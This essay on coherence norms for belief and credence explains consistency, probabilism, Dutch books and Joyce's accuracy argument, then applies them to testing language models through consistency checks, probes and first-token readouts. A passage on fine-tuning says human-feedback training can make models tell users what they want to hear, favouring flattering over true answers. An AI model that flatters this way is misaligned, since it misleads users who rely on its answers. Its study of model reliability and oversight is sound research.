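# Coherence as a Test of Rational Belief in Language Models

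## Coherence norms, beliefs and language models: the basic ideas

Coherence norms are requirements on how a thinker's beliefs fit together, whatever the facts are. The most familiar one forbids believing both a claim and its denial. Others concern degrees of belief, which on the usual view should obey the laws of probability. Philosophers developed these norms with people in mind, but in recent years computer scientists and economists have turned them into tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester asks a model logically related questions and checks whether the answers could all be right together.

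Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put two such questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It also answered no in 126 of 200 separate runs when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The paper includes one response to each question, with the reasoning the model wrote before answering. In the response about the river, the model compared hemispheres. In the response about the salt flat, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

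One of the model's answers is false, because the salt flat does lie south of the river. Even without an atlas, a reader can tell that the answers cannot all be right. The model denied that either place was south of the other, which is possible only if they share a latitude, yet it also put them in different hemispheres. This second objection is about how the answers fit together, and it needs no geography beyond what the model supplied. It is less clear whether the inconsistency shows a fault in the model itself, since two encyclopedias on one shelf can contradict each other without making the shelf irrational.

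### Full belief and credence

To fully believe a proposition is to take it to be true, without degrees. This is often too coarse to describe how confident someone is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is sure of being alive, fairly confident of staying alive until their next conference talk, and less confident that the talk will go well. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences and write them as numbers from 0 to 1.

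A credence is different from a belief about chances, though the two are easily confused. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with Paris in *Are Language Models Rational?*. Someone with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France has a very strong belief about geography, while someone who believes that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France has a belief about a chance, and a rather odd one. The difference is clearer with a coin. Someone who has inspected it may have credence 0.99 that its chance of landing heads is one half, and therefore have credence 0.5 that it will land heads.

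Beliefs about probabilities can contradict each other. A person who believes that the probability of rain is 90% and that the probability of no rain is 60% has two full beliefs that cannot both be true. When a model's output includes the sentence "there is a 90% chance of rain", a tester has to decide whether to treat the number as a credence or as part of the content of a full belief.

In either case, the tester can measure only stated belief, which is the belief expressed in the model's answers or in its probabilities of giving them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats coherence as a property of a model's responses and leaves open whether those responses match "true" beliefs.

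### What the norms require

The basic norm for full beliefs is consistency, which forbids believing both p and not-p, for any proposition p. The norm also applies to larger sets of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. These three beliefs cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

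A companion norm, closure, requires a person to believe what plainly follows from their beliefs or else revise those beliefs. Every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences, and nobody is irrational for not believing them all. Other consequences take a long proof to find. Some philosophers therefore restrict the norm to consequences that the person recognizes, or to questions that the person cares about.

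The preface paradox is a well-known hard case even for plain consistency. An author believes each claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs are inconsistent, and the author knows it, yet the author seems sensible. We can see why by looking at the author's credences, or degrees of belief. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each, the author's credence that all of them are true should be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. These credences are coherent even though the full beliefs are inconsistent. Philosophers still disagree about whether the author breaks a coherence norm at all.

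For credences, the view called probabilism holds that they ought to obey the axioms of probability. Writing cr(p) for the credence in p, the axioms are:

- cr(p) is never negative.
- cr(p) = 1 if p is true in every possibility, as a logical truth is.
- If p and q cannot both be true, then cr(p or q) = cr(p) + cr(q).

Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so the credences in them must sum to 1. This gives the rule for negation, cr(not-p) = 1 − cr(p). Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation breaks this rule and would accept as fair a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

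The axioms also limit credence in a conjunction. Whenever p is true, exactly one of "p and q" and "p and not-q" is true. So cr(p) = cr(p and q) + cr(p and not-q), and since neither term is negative, cr(p and q) can be no higher than cr(p). By the same reasoning, it can be no higher than cr(q). It must also be at least cr(p) + cr(q) − 1. A coherent thinker with credences of 0.8 in p and 0.7 in q may therefore have any credence from 0.5 to 0.7 in "p and q".

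Taken literally, probabilism requires a thinker to have a credence in every proposition that can be built from those they have considered, and credence 1 in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. This can sound impossibly demanding, but many philosophers reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even if no one reaches it. A weaker version, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, allows a thinker to have no credence in some propositions. It requires only that the credences they do have could be extended to a complete probability assignment without changing any of them. This version suits tests of language models because a tester can collect only a finite number of answers.

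### Coherence is not the same as following the evidence

Someone could believe, without contradiction, that the Moon landings were staged, that the photographs and rock samples are forgeries, and that every scientist who vouches for them is part of the plot. If shown a new document, this person would call it another forgery. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulations*, takes this habit of dismissing any counter-evidence to be a central characteristic of conspiracy theories. Real believers are often less consistent, and some are said to hold several conspiracy theories that contradict one another. But a consistent believer is possible, and would satisfy every norm in the previous section and still be at fault, because the evidence does not support their beliefs.

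Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding properly to reasons, including evidence. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, illustrate the difference with two brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after several failed attempts he also believes that he cannot fly. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly. Tim's beliefs are coherent and Tom's are not, even though Tim has one more belief that defies the evidence.

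Not everyone accepts that incoherence and lack of evidential support are separate faults. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter has proposed that a combination of beliefs is incoherent when, whatever the evidence, at least one of the beliefs must lack support. This works well for believing both p and not-p, but less well for credences. Suppose, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in p, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in not-p. A person with 0.61 in p and 0.40 in not-p has two credences that are each reasonable but add up to 1.01. If evidence can be permissive in this way, which some philosophers deny, then incoherence is a separate fault, because credences can be incoherent even when each is reasonable on its own.

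Tom's combination of beliefs violates the coherence norms. He could comply with them by giving up the belief that he is Superman, or equally well by concluding that he can fly, which would put him in Tim's position. The norms don't determine which change he should make, because only the evidence favours one over the other.

Many philosophers build this neutrality into the norm itself. On the wide-scope reading, Tom must either drop a premise or accept the conclusion. On the narrow-scope reading, anyone who believes the premises is required to believe the conclusion, so Tom's fantasy would require him to believe that he can fly. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that it is more rational to accept a conclusion because one believes the premises than to drop a premise merely because one doesn't believe the conclusion. They have a point about good reasoning, but the wide reading is the useful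 one for scoring a set of answers, since a tester cannot tell from a contradiction alone which answer to correct. In the case of the river and the salt flat, the tester has to check the answers against the atlas.

### Norms at a time and norms over time

Consistency, closure and probabilism all concern beliefs held at the same time. Other norms concern how beliefs should change. The standard one for credences is conditionalization. When a thinker learns evidence E and nothing else, their new credence in any proposition X should equal the old cr(X and E) divided by the old cr(E). In effect, the thinker rules out every possibility that conflicts with E and scales up their credences in the rest proportionally.

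The Moon-landing sceptic can satisfy this norm too. Suppose the sceptic has credence 0.9 that the landings were staged, and thinks the space agency would deny it with probability 0.95 whether or not they were. If the agency denies it, the sceptic's new credence should be the old credence in "staged, and the agency denies it" (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) divided by the old credence in a denial (0.95). The result is 0.9, so the denial should leave the sceptic's credence unchanged. The philosophical paper *Bayesian Belief Protection* (2022) argues more generally that a believer can follow the rules and keep a conspiracy belief despite contrary evidence, if the believer also holds auxiliary assumptions that the evidence counts against instead.

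The two kinds of norm together still leave the starting credences open. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians want a further norm, for instance that credences should be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Some philosophers hold that there are no norms over time for belief, only norms at a single time.

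### How models are trained and queried

The phrase "at the same time" is clear enough for a person, but its meaning for a language model depends on how the model works. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(t_n | t_1, …, t_{n−1}). To produce an answer, the program usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. This random draw is how Gemini could answer no to the same question in 126 runs but not in the other 74. The model's probabilities are for tokens, whereas credences are in propositions, so inferring credences from those probabilities requires an argument.

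The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the next-token probabilities match a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, they train the model further for some purpose. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Hofweber and colleagues point out that raters can reward many qualities besides a good match to the training text, such as being helpful, concise or truthful.

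After training, a model's weights normally stay the same from one user to the next, but its context window varies. This is the text the model can draw on while it produces a response. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. In most current Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens. Each message and reply in a conversation goes into the window, so later answers can draw on earlier ones.

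Nothing passes from one conversation to another by default. Anthropic describes its developer interface for Claude as handling "stateless multi-turn conversations", which means the developer's program has to send the whole history again at every turn. Some chat applications add a memory feature that carries information across chats, but a tester can avoid it by querying the model directly. In their basic set-up, Andrews and Sarkar queried models directly and put each question in its own session, to mimic different users asking different things.

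Two separate sessions with a model share only its weights. If their answers conflict, the model cannot have changed its mind because of something it learned in between, since nothing learned in one session reaches the other. It therefore seems fair to hold answers from separate sessions to the norms for beliefs held at a single time, even if the sessions are a week apart. New text within one conversation is the closest thing a model has to new evidence, though Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the notion of evidence yet makes clear sense for language models.

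### Why testers want a test with no answer key

An ordinary benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones that somebody has written down, but for a growing range of questions nobody can supply the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes an alternative, which is to find a rule for how the true answers to related questions must be related, and then look for answers that break it. In the paper's example, someone who knows nothing about football can check a forecaster's predictions for the 2026 World Cup, which was then three years away. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win without surviving.

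The method works even when the system being tested is far better than its testers. Fluri and colleagues ran it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays above any human level. Rotating or mirroring the board in ways that make no difference to the game sometimes changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%, an error that a novice can recognize. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats tests of this kind as part of scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

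Coherence tests are also inexpensive. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that a tester can generate the questions by machine, with their logical relations fixed in advance, and needs no labels, outcomes or human raters. Human subjects soon tire of answering so many combinations, but a model will answer as many as the tester can pay for. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 responses from 15 models to questions about future stock returns, and could have scored their coherence before the market opened.

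Such tests are still useful for the newest models. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares 26 models on reworded versions of the same statistics questions and finds that later releases are generally more consistent. But the seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence* (2026) still differ by a factor of about 4.5 on a test of whether credences add up across cases as the law of total probability requires.

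A failed coherence check proves much more than a passed one. A failed check on yes-or-no answers proves that at least one of them is false, though not which, and a failed check on credences proves that at least one of them has to change. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible starting credences and terrible aims. Even on everyday questions, agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied how four sets of financial questions were presented to models from two leading families, and found that the models gave 60% of their wrong answers with high consistency.

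## Whether coherence norms apply to a language model

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if the norms of rationality do not apply to it. An irrational person is subject to those norms and violates them. A toaster is arational because it has no beliefs that could be inconsistent. Two encyclopedias that disagree are also arational. If a language model is like the encyclopedias, a contradiction between its answers shows that one of them is wrong, but not that the model is irrational.

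Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model's behaviour comes from internal states that represent the world, as human behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, and whether those states ought to cohere. They set aside a weaker sense of "rational", in which any machine is rational if it works properly.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that reliable answers are not enough to show that a model has beliefs. Many models reliably name the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it, and to know something is to believe it. But people can also learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and the snow only carries that information without knowing it. The same might be true of a model.

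Some researchers doubt that a model's internal states represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that they do, but point out that representing the world is not enough to make a state a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, whereas believing it would be a mistake even if the belief gave them more confidence in the kitchen. On this view, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective however useful it is.

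Their argument about models that have only had pre-training goes like this:

1. An internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on the model's task.
3. A pre-trained model has one task, which is to predict how text continues.
4. So its internal states are defective when they make its predictions worse, and not simply when they are false.
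5. So none of them is a belief, and norms for beliefs do not apply to the model.

A pre-trained model might still build an internal picture of the world, because such a picture helps it predict text. This is consistent with the argument, since the picture's truth would matter only as a means to prediction. If an inaccurate but simpler picture were the most efficient way to learn the text, it would still serve that purpose.

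Coherence norms fit pre-training even less well. The training text comes from many people who disagree, so it contradicts itself, and a model that learned it perfectly would reproduce the contradictions. A person's evidence can conflict too, but the world it describes contains no contradictions, so someone with contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something in the world. A pre-trained model with contradictory states may still represent its training text accurately.

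Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can make truth part of the standard for a model's internal states. If human raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, the training selects those states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. Connecting a model to a camera could also make its states answerable to the world, as perception does for people. Or developers could pre-train a model on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on the purpose of the training. They conclude that a model of any of these kinds "might well have beliefs". If it does, it ought to be consistent, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

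Step 2 is open to an objection from evolution. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) discuss the claim that a language model cannot really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They think this claim mistakenly infers how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that much, since they allow that a pre-trained model may track the truth as a means to its goal. But if human beliefs have truth as their standard even though selection favoured reproduction, then the goal of the process that shaped a system does not settle the standard for its states, and pre-trained models might have beliefs after all. If the goal does settle the standard, then a false belief that helps someone to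 reproduce is not defective. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that people get the standard from perception and learning, not from evolution, but they admit that it is unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard.

### The accuracy argument for probabilism

A credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so the argument needs another step to get from truth to the laws of probability. Hofweber and colleagues take this step from Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), which treats credences as estimates rather than guesses. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits is equally wrong whether the player gets three or ten, but an estimate of two hits is more accurate if the player gets three. A credence is an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one.

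One common measure of closeness is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each proposition's credence and its truth value. A lower score means greater accuracy. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in both p and not-p. If p is true, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If p is false, the two terms swap and the score is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so we can tell that they are more accurate without knowing whether p is true.

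The same thing happens when credences add up to less than 1. In Joyce's example, a person has credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, and would do better with 0.7 and 0.3.

| Credences in p and not-p | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

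Geometry shows why this always works for a proposition p and its negation. A pair of credences (a, b) can be treated as a point in a plane. The possible truth values are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line segment between them, where a + b = 1. If (a, b) is off this line, the perpendicular from it meets the line at a coherent pair. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (a, b) to either end of the segment is the squared length of the perpendicular plus the squared distance from that coherent pair to the same end. Moving to the coherent pair therefore lowers the score by the squared length of the perpendicular, whether p is true or false. That squared length is (a + b − 1)²/2, which for credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

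The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that the result extends to larger sets of propositions and to many other measures of accuracy. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible state of affairs, but no alternative is more accurate than a coherent set in all of them. For instance, moving from credences of 0.5 in p and 0.5 in not-p to 0.7 and 0.3 improves the score if p is true but makes it much worse if p is false.

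A Dutch book shows that incoherent credences can cost a bettor money. That is a practical reason to avoid them, but it is less clear that the Dutch book shows anything wrong with how they represent the world. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a tester can offer a language model a bet but cannot pay it, and that it is unclear whether the model would care about money if it had any. Joyce wanted an argument for coherence that does not depend on money, and his accuracy argument requires only that the model's credences aim at the truth.

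The theorem does, however, assume that the accuracy measure is continuous and strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. Plain distance, without squaring, is not strictly proper, since someone with credence 0.7 in p would expect to do best by moving to 1. On that measure, incoherent credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p would be at a total distance of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 from the truth, whether p is true or false. Coherent credences of 0.5 in each would be at the same distance, so they would be no more accurate.

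Another assumption is that it is irrational to keep one's credences when some other set is sure to be more accurate. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have challenged this with the example of a trick coin. Someone knows that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is sure to have a better Brier score than theirs has a credence in heads other than 0.7, which conflicts with the evidence. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 fits the evidence, but if the coin lands tails, it has a worse Brier score (0.98) than the original pair (0.65). The guaranteed gain in accuracy may therefore not be enough to make the original credences irrational, although Joyce and others have defended the argument against this objection.

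The argument also assumes that credences do not influence the facts. If a mind-reader made p true for anyone with credence 0.8 in p and 0.1 in not-p, and made everyone else's credences inaccurate, that incoherent pair would be the best one to have. In practice, a forecast that many people read can change what happens, so the assumption may fail for some questions people ask language models.

The same reasoning supports a weaker norm for full beliefs. Suppose that a true belief scores 1 point, a false belief scores −3, and suspending judgement scores 0. Someone who believes both p and not-p is sure to score 1 − 3 = −2 and would do better to suspend judgement on both. But suppose a lottery has ten tickets, exactly one of which will win. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has ten beliefs that cannot all be true, yet they are sure to score 9 − 3 = 6, and no alternative does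 better in every case. Aiming at the truth is therefore a reason not to believe both p and not-p, but it does not always rule out a larger inconsistent set of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues' short argument for consistency, that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, does not address such cases.

### What fine-tuning rewards

All of this presupposes a model that aims at the truth, and fine-tuning may not produce one. Hofweber and colleagues themselves worry that a rater can reward only what the rater believes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe training on human feedback as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If approval is the real standard, a model that tells one user that p and another that not-p may meet that standard both times. Raters also disagree, so their ratings can pass on contradictions just as the training text does.

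Hofweber and colleagues compare this with the human case, where perception may connect people only with how the world appears. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since few people conclude from illusions that humans have no beliefs. It works best for questions whose answers raters can check. When raters prefer a flattering answer to a true one, training favours the flattering one.

Even a rater who knows all the answers might not reward coherence, as the accuracy argument requires. Suppose the rater awards one point for each correct answer, and a model says yes with probability 0.6 both when asked whether p and when asked whether not-p. Hofweber and colleagues derive credences from a model's probabilities of assenting and dissenting, so on their definition this model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. If p is true, the model's expected score is 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on the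 other, for a total of 1. The total is also 1 if p is false, and it would be 1 in both cases with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

This reward is equivalent to measuring plain distance from the truth, so it gives the incoherent pair no disadvantage. It favours certainty in whichever answer is more likely, which is coherent, but the evidence rarely supports certainty. Philosophers can reply that the right measure of accuracy follows from the nature of belief, not from how developers assign rewards. That reply is harder for Hofweber and colleagues to make, because on their account training gives a model its aim.

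### Incoherence from learning the data well

Fine-tuning also does not erase the earlier task of learning the training text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with both kinds of training faces conflicting requirements, because it ought to learn text that contradicts itself and also ought to have true, and therefore consistent, beliefs. If such a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to form consistent beliefs or it may have learned its text well, and its answers alone do not show which. A failed coherence test is therefore not enough to show that a model is irrational, even if the model is truth-seeking.

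They suggest separating the two explanations by controlling the training text. If a model pre-trained only on consistent text still contradicted itself, the text could not be the cause. Nobody can run this experiment on today's large models, because their training text is vast, known to be inconsistent and very hard to check. In a companion study, some of the same researchers therefore trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text.

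Hofweber and colleagues take this result largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models. But a model that only learned its training text would show the same pattern. A model more coherent than its training text would be better evidence, especially if fine-tuning for truthfulness widened the gap.

### Coherence and reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether even people have a reason to be coherent. Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that in general they don't. He held that incoherent people feel pressure to change because of what they already believe about their reasons, and that coherence has no authority beyond that. Benjamin Kiesewetter also treats reasons as more basic than coherence, but he thinks incoherence really is irrational because it guarantees that at least one of the beliefs lacks support. In *Review of Fitting Things Together*, he argues that this view is simpler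 than its rivals and explains more. It treats incoherence and disregard of evidence as the same general kind of failure, and it explains why calling someone irrational is a criticism.

Alex Worsnip holds that coherence is a separate kind of rationality, and his paper *What is (in)coherence?* defines incoherence without mentioning evidence. Attitudes are incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who has them together is disposed to give one up under "full transparency", when they know and consciously acknowledge that they have them all. In one of Worsnip's examples, someone intends to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating, and knows that the only way to do so is to call today. This person might never form the intention to call, because they avoid thinking about the two things together. But if they said that they certainly intended to tell the friend, that this required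 a call today, and that they had no intention of calling, it would sound like a joke. Someone who could calmly say all that would not really intend to tell the friend.

Worsnip also argues that incoherent attitudes can each have good support, and that people can sometimes become coherent only by disregarding their reasons. This may be true of the author in the preface paradox. Kiesewetter replies that a good theory may overrule intuitions about less central cases, and that Worsnip's own theory overrules some too. For example, Worsnip's theory may have to allow that people can be coherent even if they don't intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Kiesewetter also asks why coherence should matter for its own sake any more than grammar does. People usually have reasons to speak grammatically, such as making themselves understood, but the rules of grammar are not themselves reasons.

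The dispute affects what a failed test means. On Kiesewetter's view, if a model's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them lacks support, but this makes sense only if the model has evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that present models have any, while Herrmann and Levinstein count a model's training data and prompts as its evidence. If those do count, a model whose evidence on a question is evenly divided should suspend judgement, and the conflict in that evidence would not excuse believing both sides. On Kolodny's view, a contradiction is not a fault in addition to holding an unsupported belief, so a tester who finds one still has to ask what reasons there are for each answer.

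Worsnip's definition makes the conditions of the test important. A model that gives contradictory answers in separate sessions resembles a person who never thinks about two of their attitudes together, and such a person can still be incoherent. But if a model had both answers in its context window, acknowledged both, and showed no tendency to revise either, it would be doubtful whether the answers expressed beliefs at all.

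### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs

Interpretationists make rationality part of what it is to have beliefs. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), citing the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, describes a version on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Davidson held that beliefs must form a largely coherent system, and that isolated "beliefs" that did not fit together would not be beliefs. People can have a few contradictory beliefs, but only if most of their beliefs fit together. Someone who answered every question at random would not have thousands of contradictory beliefs, because no hypothesis about their beliefs would help predict their next answer.

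Coherence is then a precondition of belief as well as a norm for it, so a failed test can mean two things. A model that is mostly coherent but sometimes slips is irrational in places, as people are, while one whose answers show no stable pattern has no beliefs on the matter and is arational. In the example of the river and the salt flat, Gemini falls between these cases. It usually denied that either place was south of the other, and a tendency to answer no predicts its answers better than any belief about which place is further south. An interpretationist might therefore say that Gemini had no such belief, even if its other answers about geography showed many beliefs.

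Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some probabilities and some decisions. They tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict one group of outputs from the other. For decisions, they required that a higher degree of belief always make the matching choice more likely.

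For the most capable models, one number per case was usually enough, and adding a second did not noticeably improve the results. Predictions based on one number scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of how often they put cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. These predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder applied them to a framing of the decision, or a setting, that they had not used to fit their statistical model. Weaker models were much less predictable.

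The experiment also shows that belief and incoherence can go together. A model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Smolin and Wilder found that such mismatches were less common in the most capable models. Their results suggest that in weaker models, the stated probability and the decision can sometimes reflect the same underlying degree of belief, which the model converts into numbers and choices on different scales. If so, the model still has a belief, and the mismatch comes from the conversion. However, the experiment deals with one uncertain question at a time, so a model could do well on it and still give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts.

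### Judging internal representations and judging answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and propose looking inside it. A model's computations may contain an internal marking of sentences as true or false, which researchers can try to read with a probe, a separate program that takes the model's internal states as input. The philosophers propose four standards for deciding whether such a marking is like a belief:

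- **Accuracy:** it marks the right sentences as true, on topics where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it roughly follows logic or the laws of probability, covers compound sentences, and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

All four criteria come in degrees. Coherence is included partly because rational beliefs are coherent and partly because good measurements agree with each other. If a probe gave very different results for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven", nobody could say what the model believed.

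Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes other researchers had trained to be accurate failed once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is not enough because a marking could be roughly coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imaginary world. Evidence that the model uses a marking can help rule out these alternatives. If researchers alter the marking and the model gets worse at telling true statements from false ones, the model was probably relying on it.

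On this approach, a failed coherence test counts against treating a particular marking as a belief, or against the probe that reads it, rather than directly against the model's rationality. If no marking meets the standards well, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would probably not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

Andrews and Sarkar avoid the question of belief by scoring only a model's answers. Their test relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no set of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. The theorem holds whether or not anyone believes the probabilities, so a failed test shows that no probability distribution fits all of the model's forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar note that users may implicitly trust that a model's forecasts come from a coherent picture of the world. If the forecasts are incoherent,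 a user who bases several decisions on them can end up with choices that together are sure to lose money, even if norms of rationality don't apply to the model.

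## How a belief is read from a model's answers

Even a test that scores only a model's answers needs a rule, called the readout, for turning those answers into beliefs. For a full belief, the tester can take a written "yes" to mean that the model believes the proposition, although this is awkward when the answers vary between runs, as when Gemini answered no about the salt flat in 126 of 200 runs. Credences are harder to read because the tester needs a number for each proposition, while the model assigns probabilities to tokens. Testers get that number from the model's probabilities for its first token, from a probability that the model writes out, from the share of yes answers over repeated runs, or from the model's internal activations.

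### The probability of the first token

The tester gives the model a question such as "Is it the case that Paris is in France?" and, without letting it write a reply, looks up the probabilities the model computes for the next token. The tester takes the probability of "yes" relative to that of "no" as the model's credence that Paris is in France.

One weakness of the first-token method is that a reply may not begin with its answer, since a chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six models multiple-choice questions about public issues and checked whether the option with the most probable first token was the one the model chose in its written reply. The two differed for 66.2% of questions with the smallest Llama 2 chat model and for 13.3% with the largest. Refusals explained only part of the gap. When the prompt included a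 sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as the largest model's answer about 85% of the time, but the model's written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found one model whose first tokens matched its written answers and were about as robust, but a tester has to check this for each model.

The probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured the probability of those same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so no rescaling could turn one set of scores into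 the other. The study measured confidence in answers the models had produced, which is narrower than credence in any proposition a tester might choose, but both measures rely on token probabilities.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that the probability a model gives a token need not equal the probability of the event the token describes. Its example is a coin biased towards heads. If the model's task is to continue text as people would, the probability of "heads" should match how often people write "heads", and people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. If its task is to give the correct answer as often as possible, it should say "heads" every time.

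### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless define credence from next-token probabilities, through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Their simplest version sets the credence in p equal to the probability of one word:

cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 and other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" and "indeed", a total of 0.10. It gives 0.15 to ways of disagreeing and the remaining 0.40 to replies such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this." The simple version yields 0.35, which is too low because it leaves out the other ways of agreeing.

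The second version adds up the probabilities of all replies that amount to assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". Writing AS for the set of these replies:

as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summed over every s in AS

This gives 0.45, which is still too low. Replies that take no side have a total probability of 0.40, and the formula treats them as if they were evidence against p. If a model avoided the question nine times out of ten, the formula could never assign it a credence above 0.1 in either p or not-p.

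The final version therefore also adds up the probabilities of all replies that amount to dissent, ds(p), and compares only assent and dissent:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the example, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Since nobody can list every form of agreement, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice, and leave it to experiments to determine how good this approximation is for a given model. A tester could instead instruct the model to reply with one of those two words, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that the instruction changes the text the model is continuing. Kim and Kang's results support this concern, since most of the change in their scores came from changes to the instruction.

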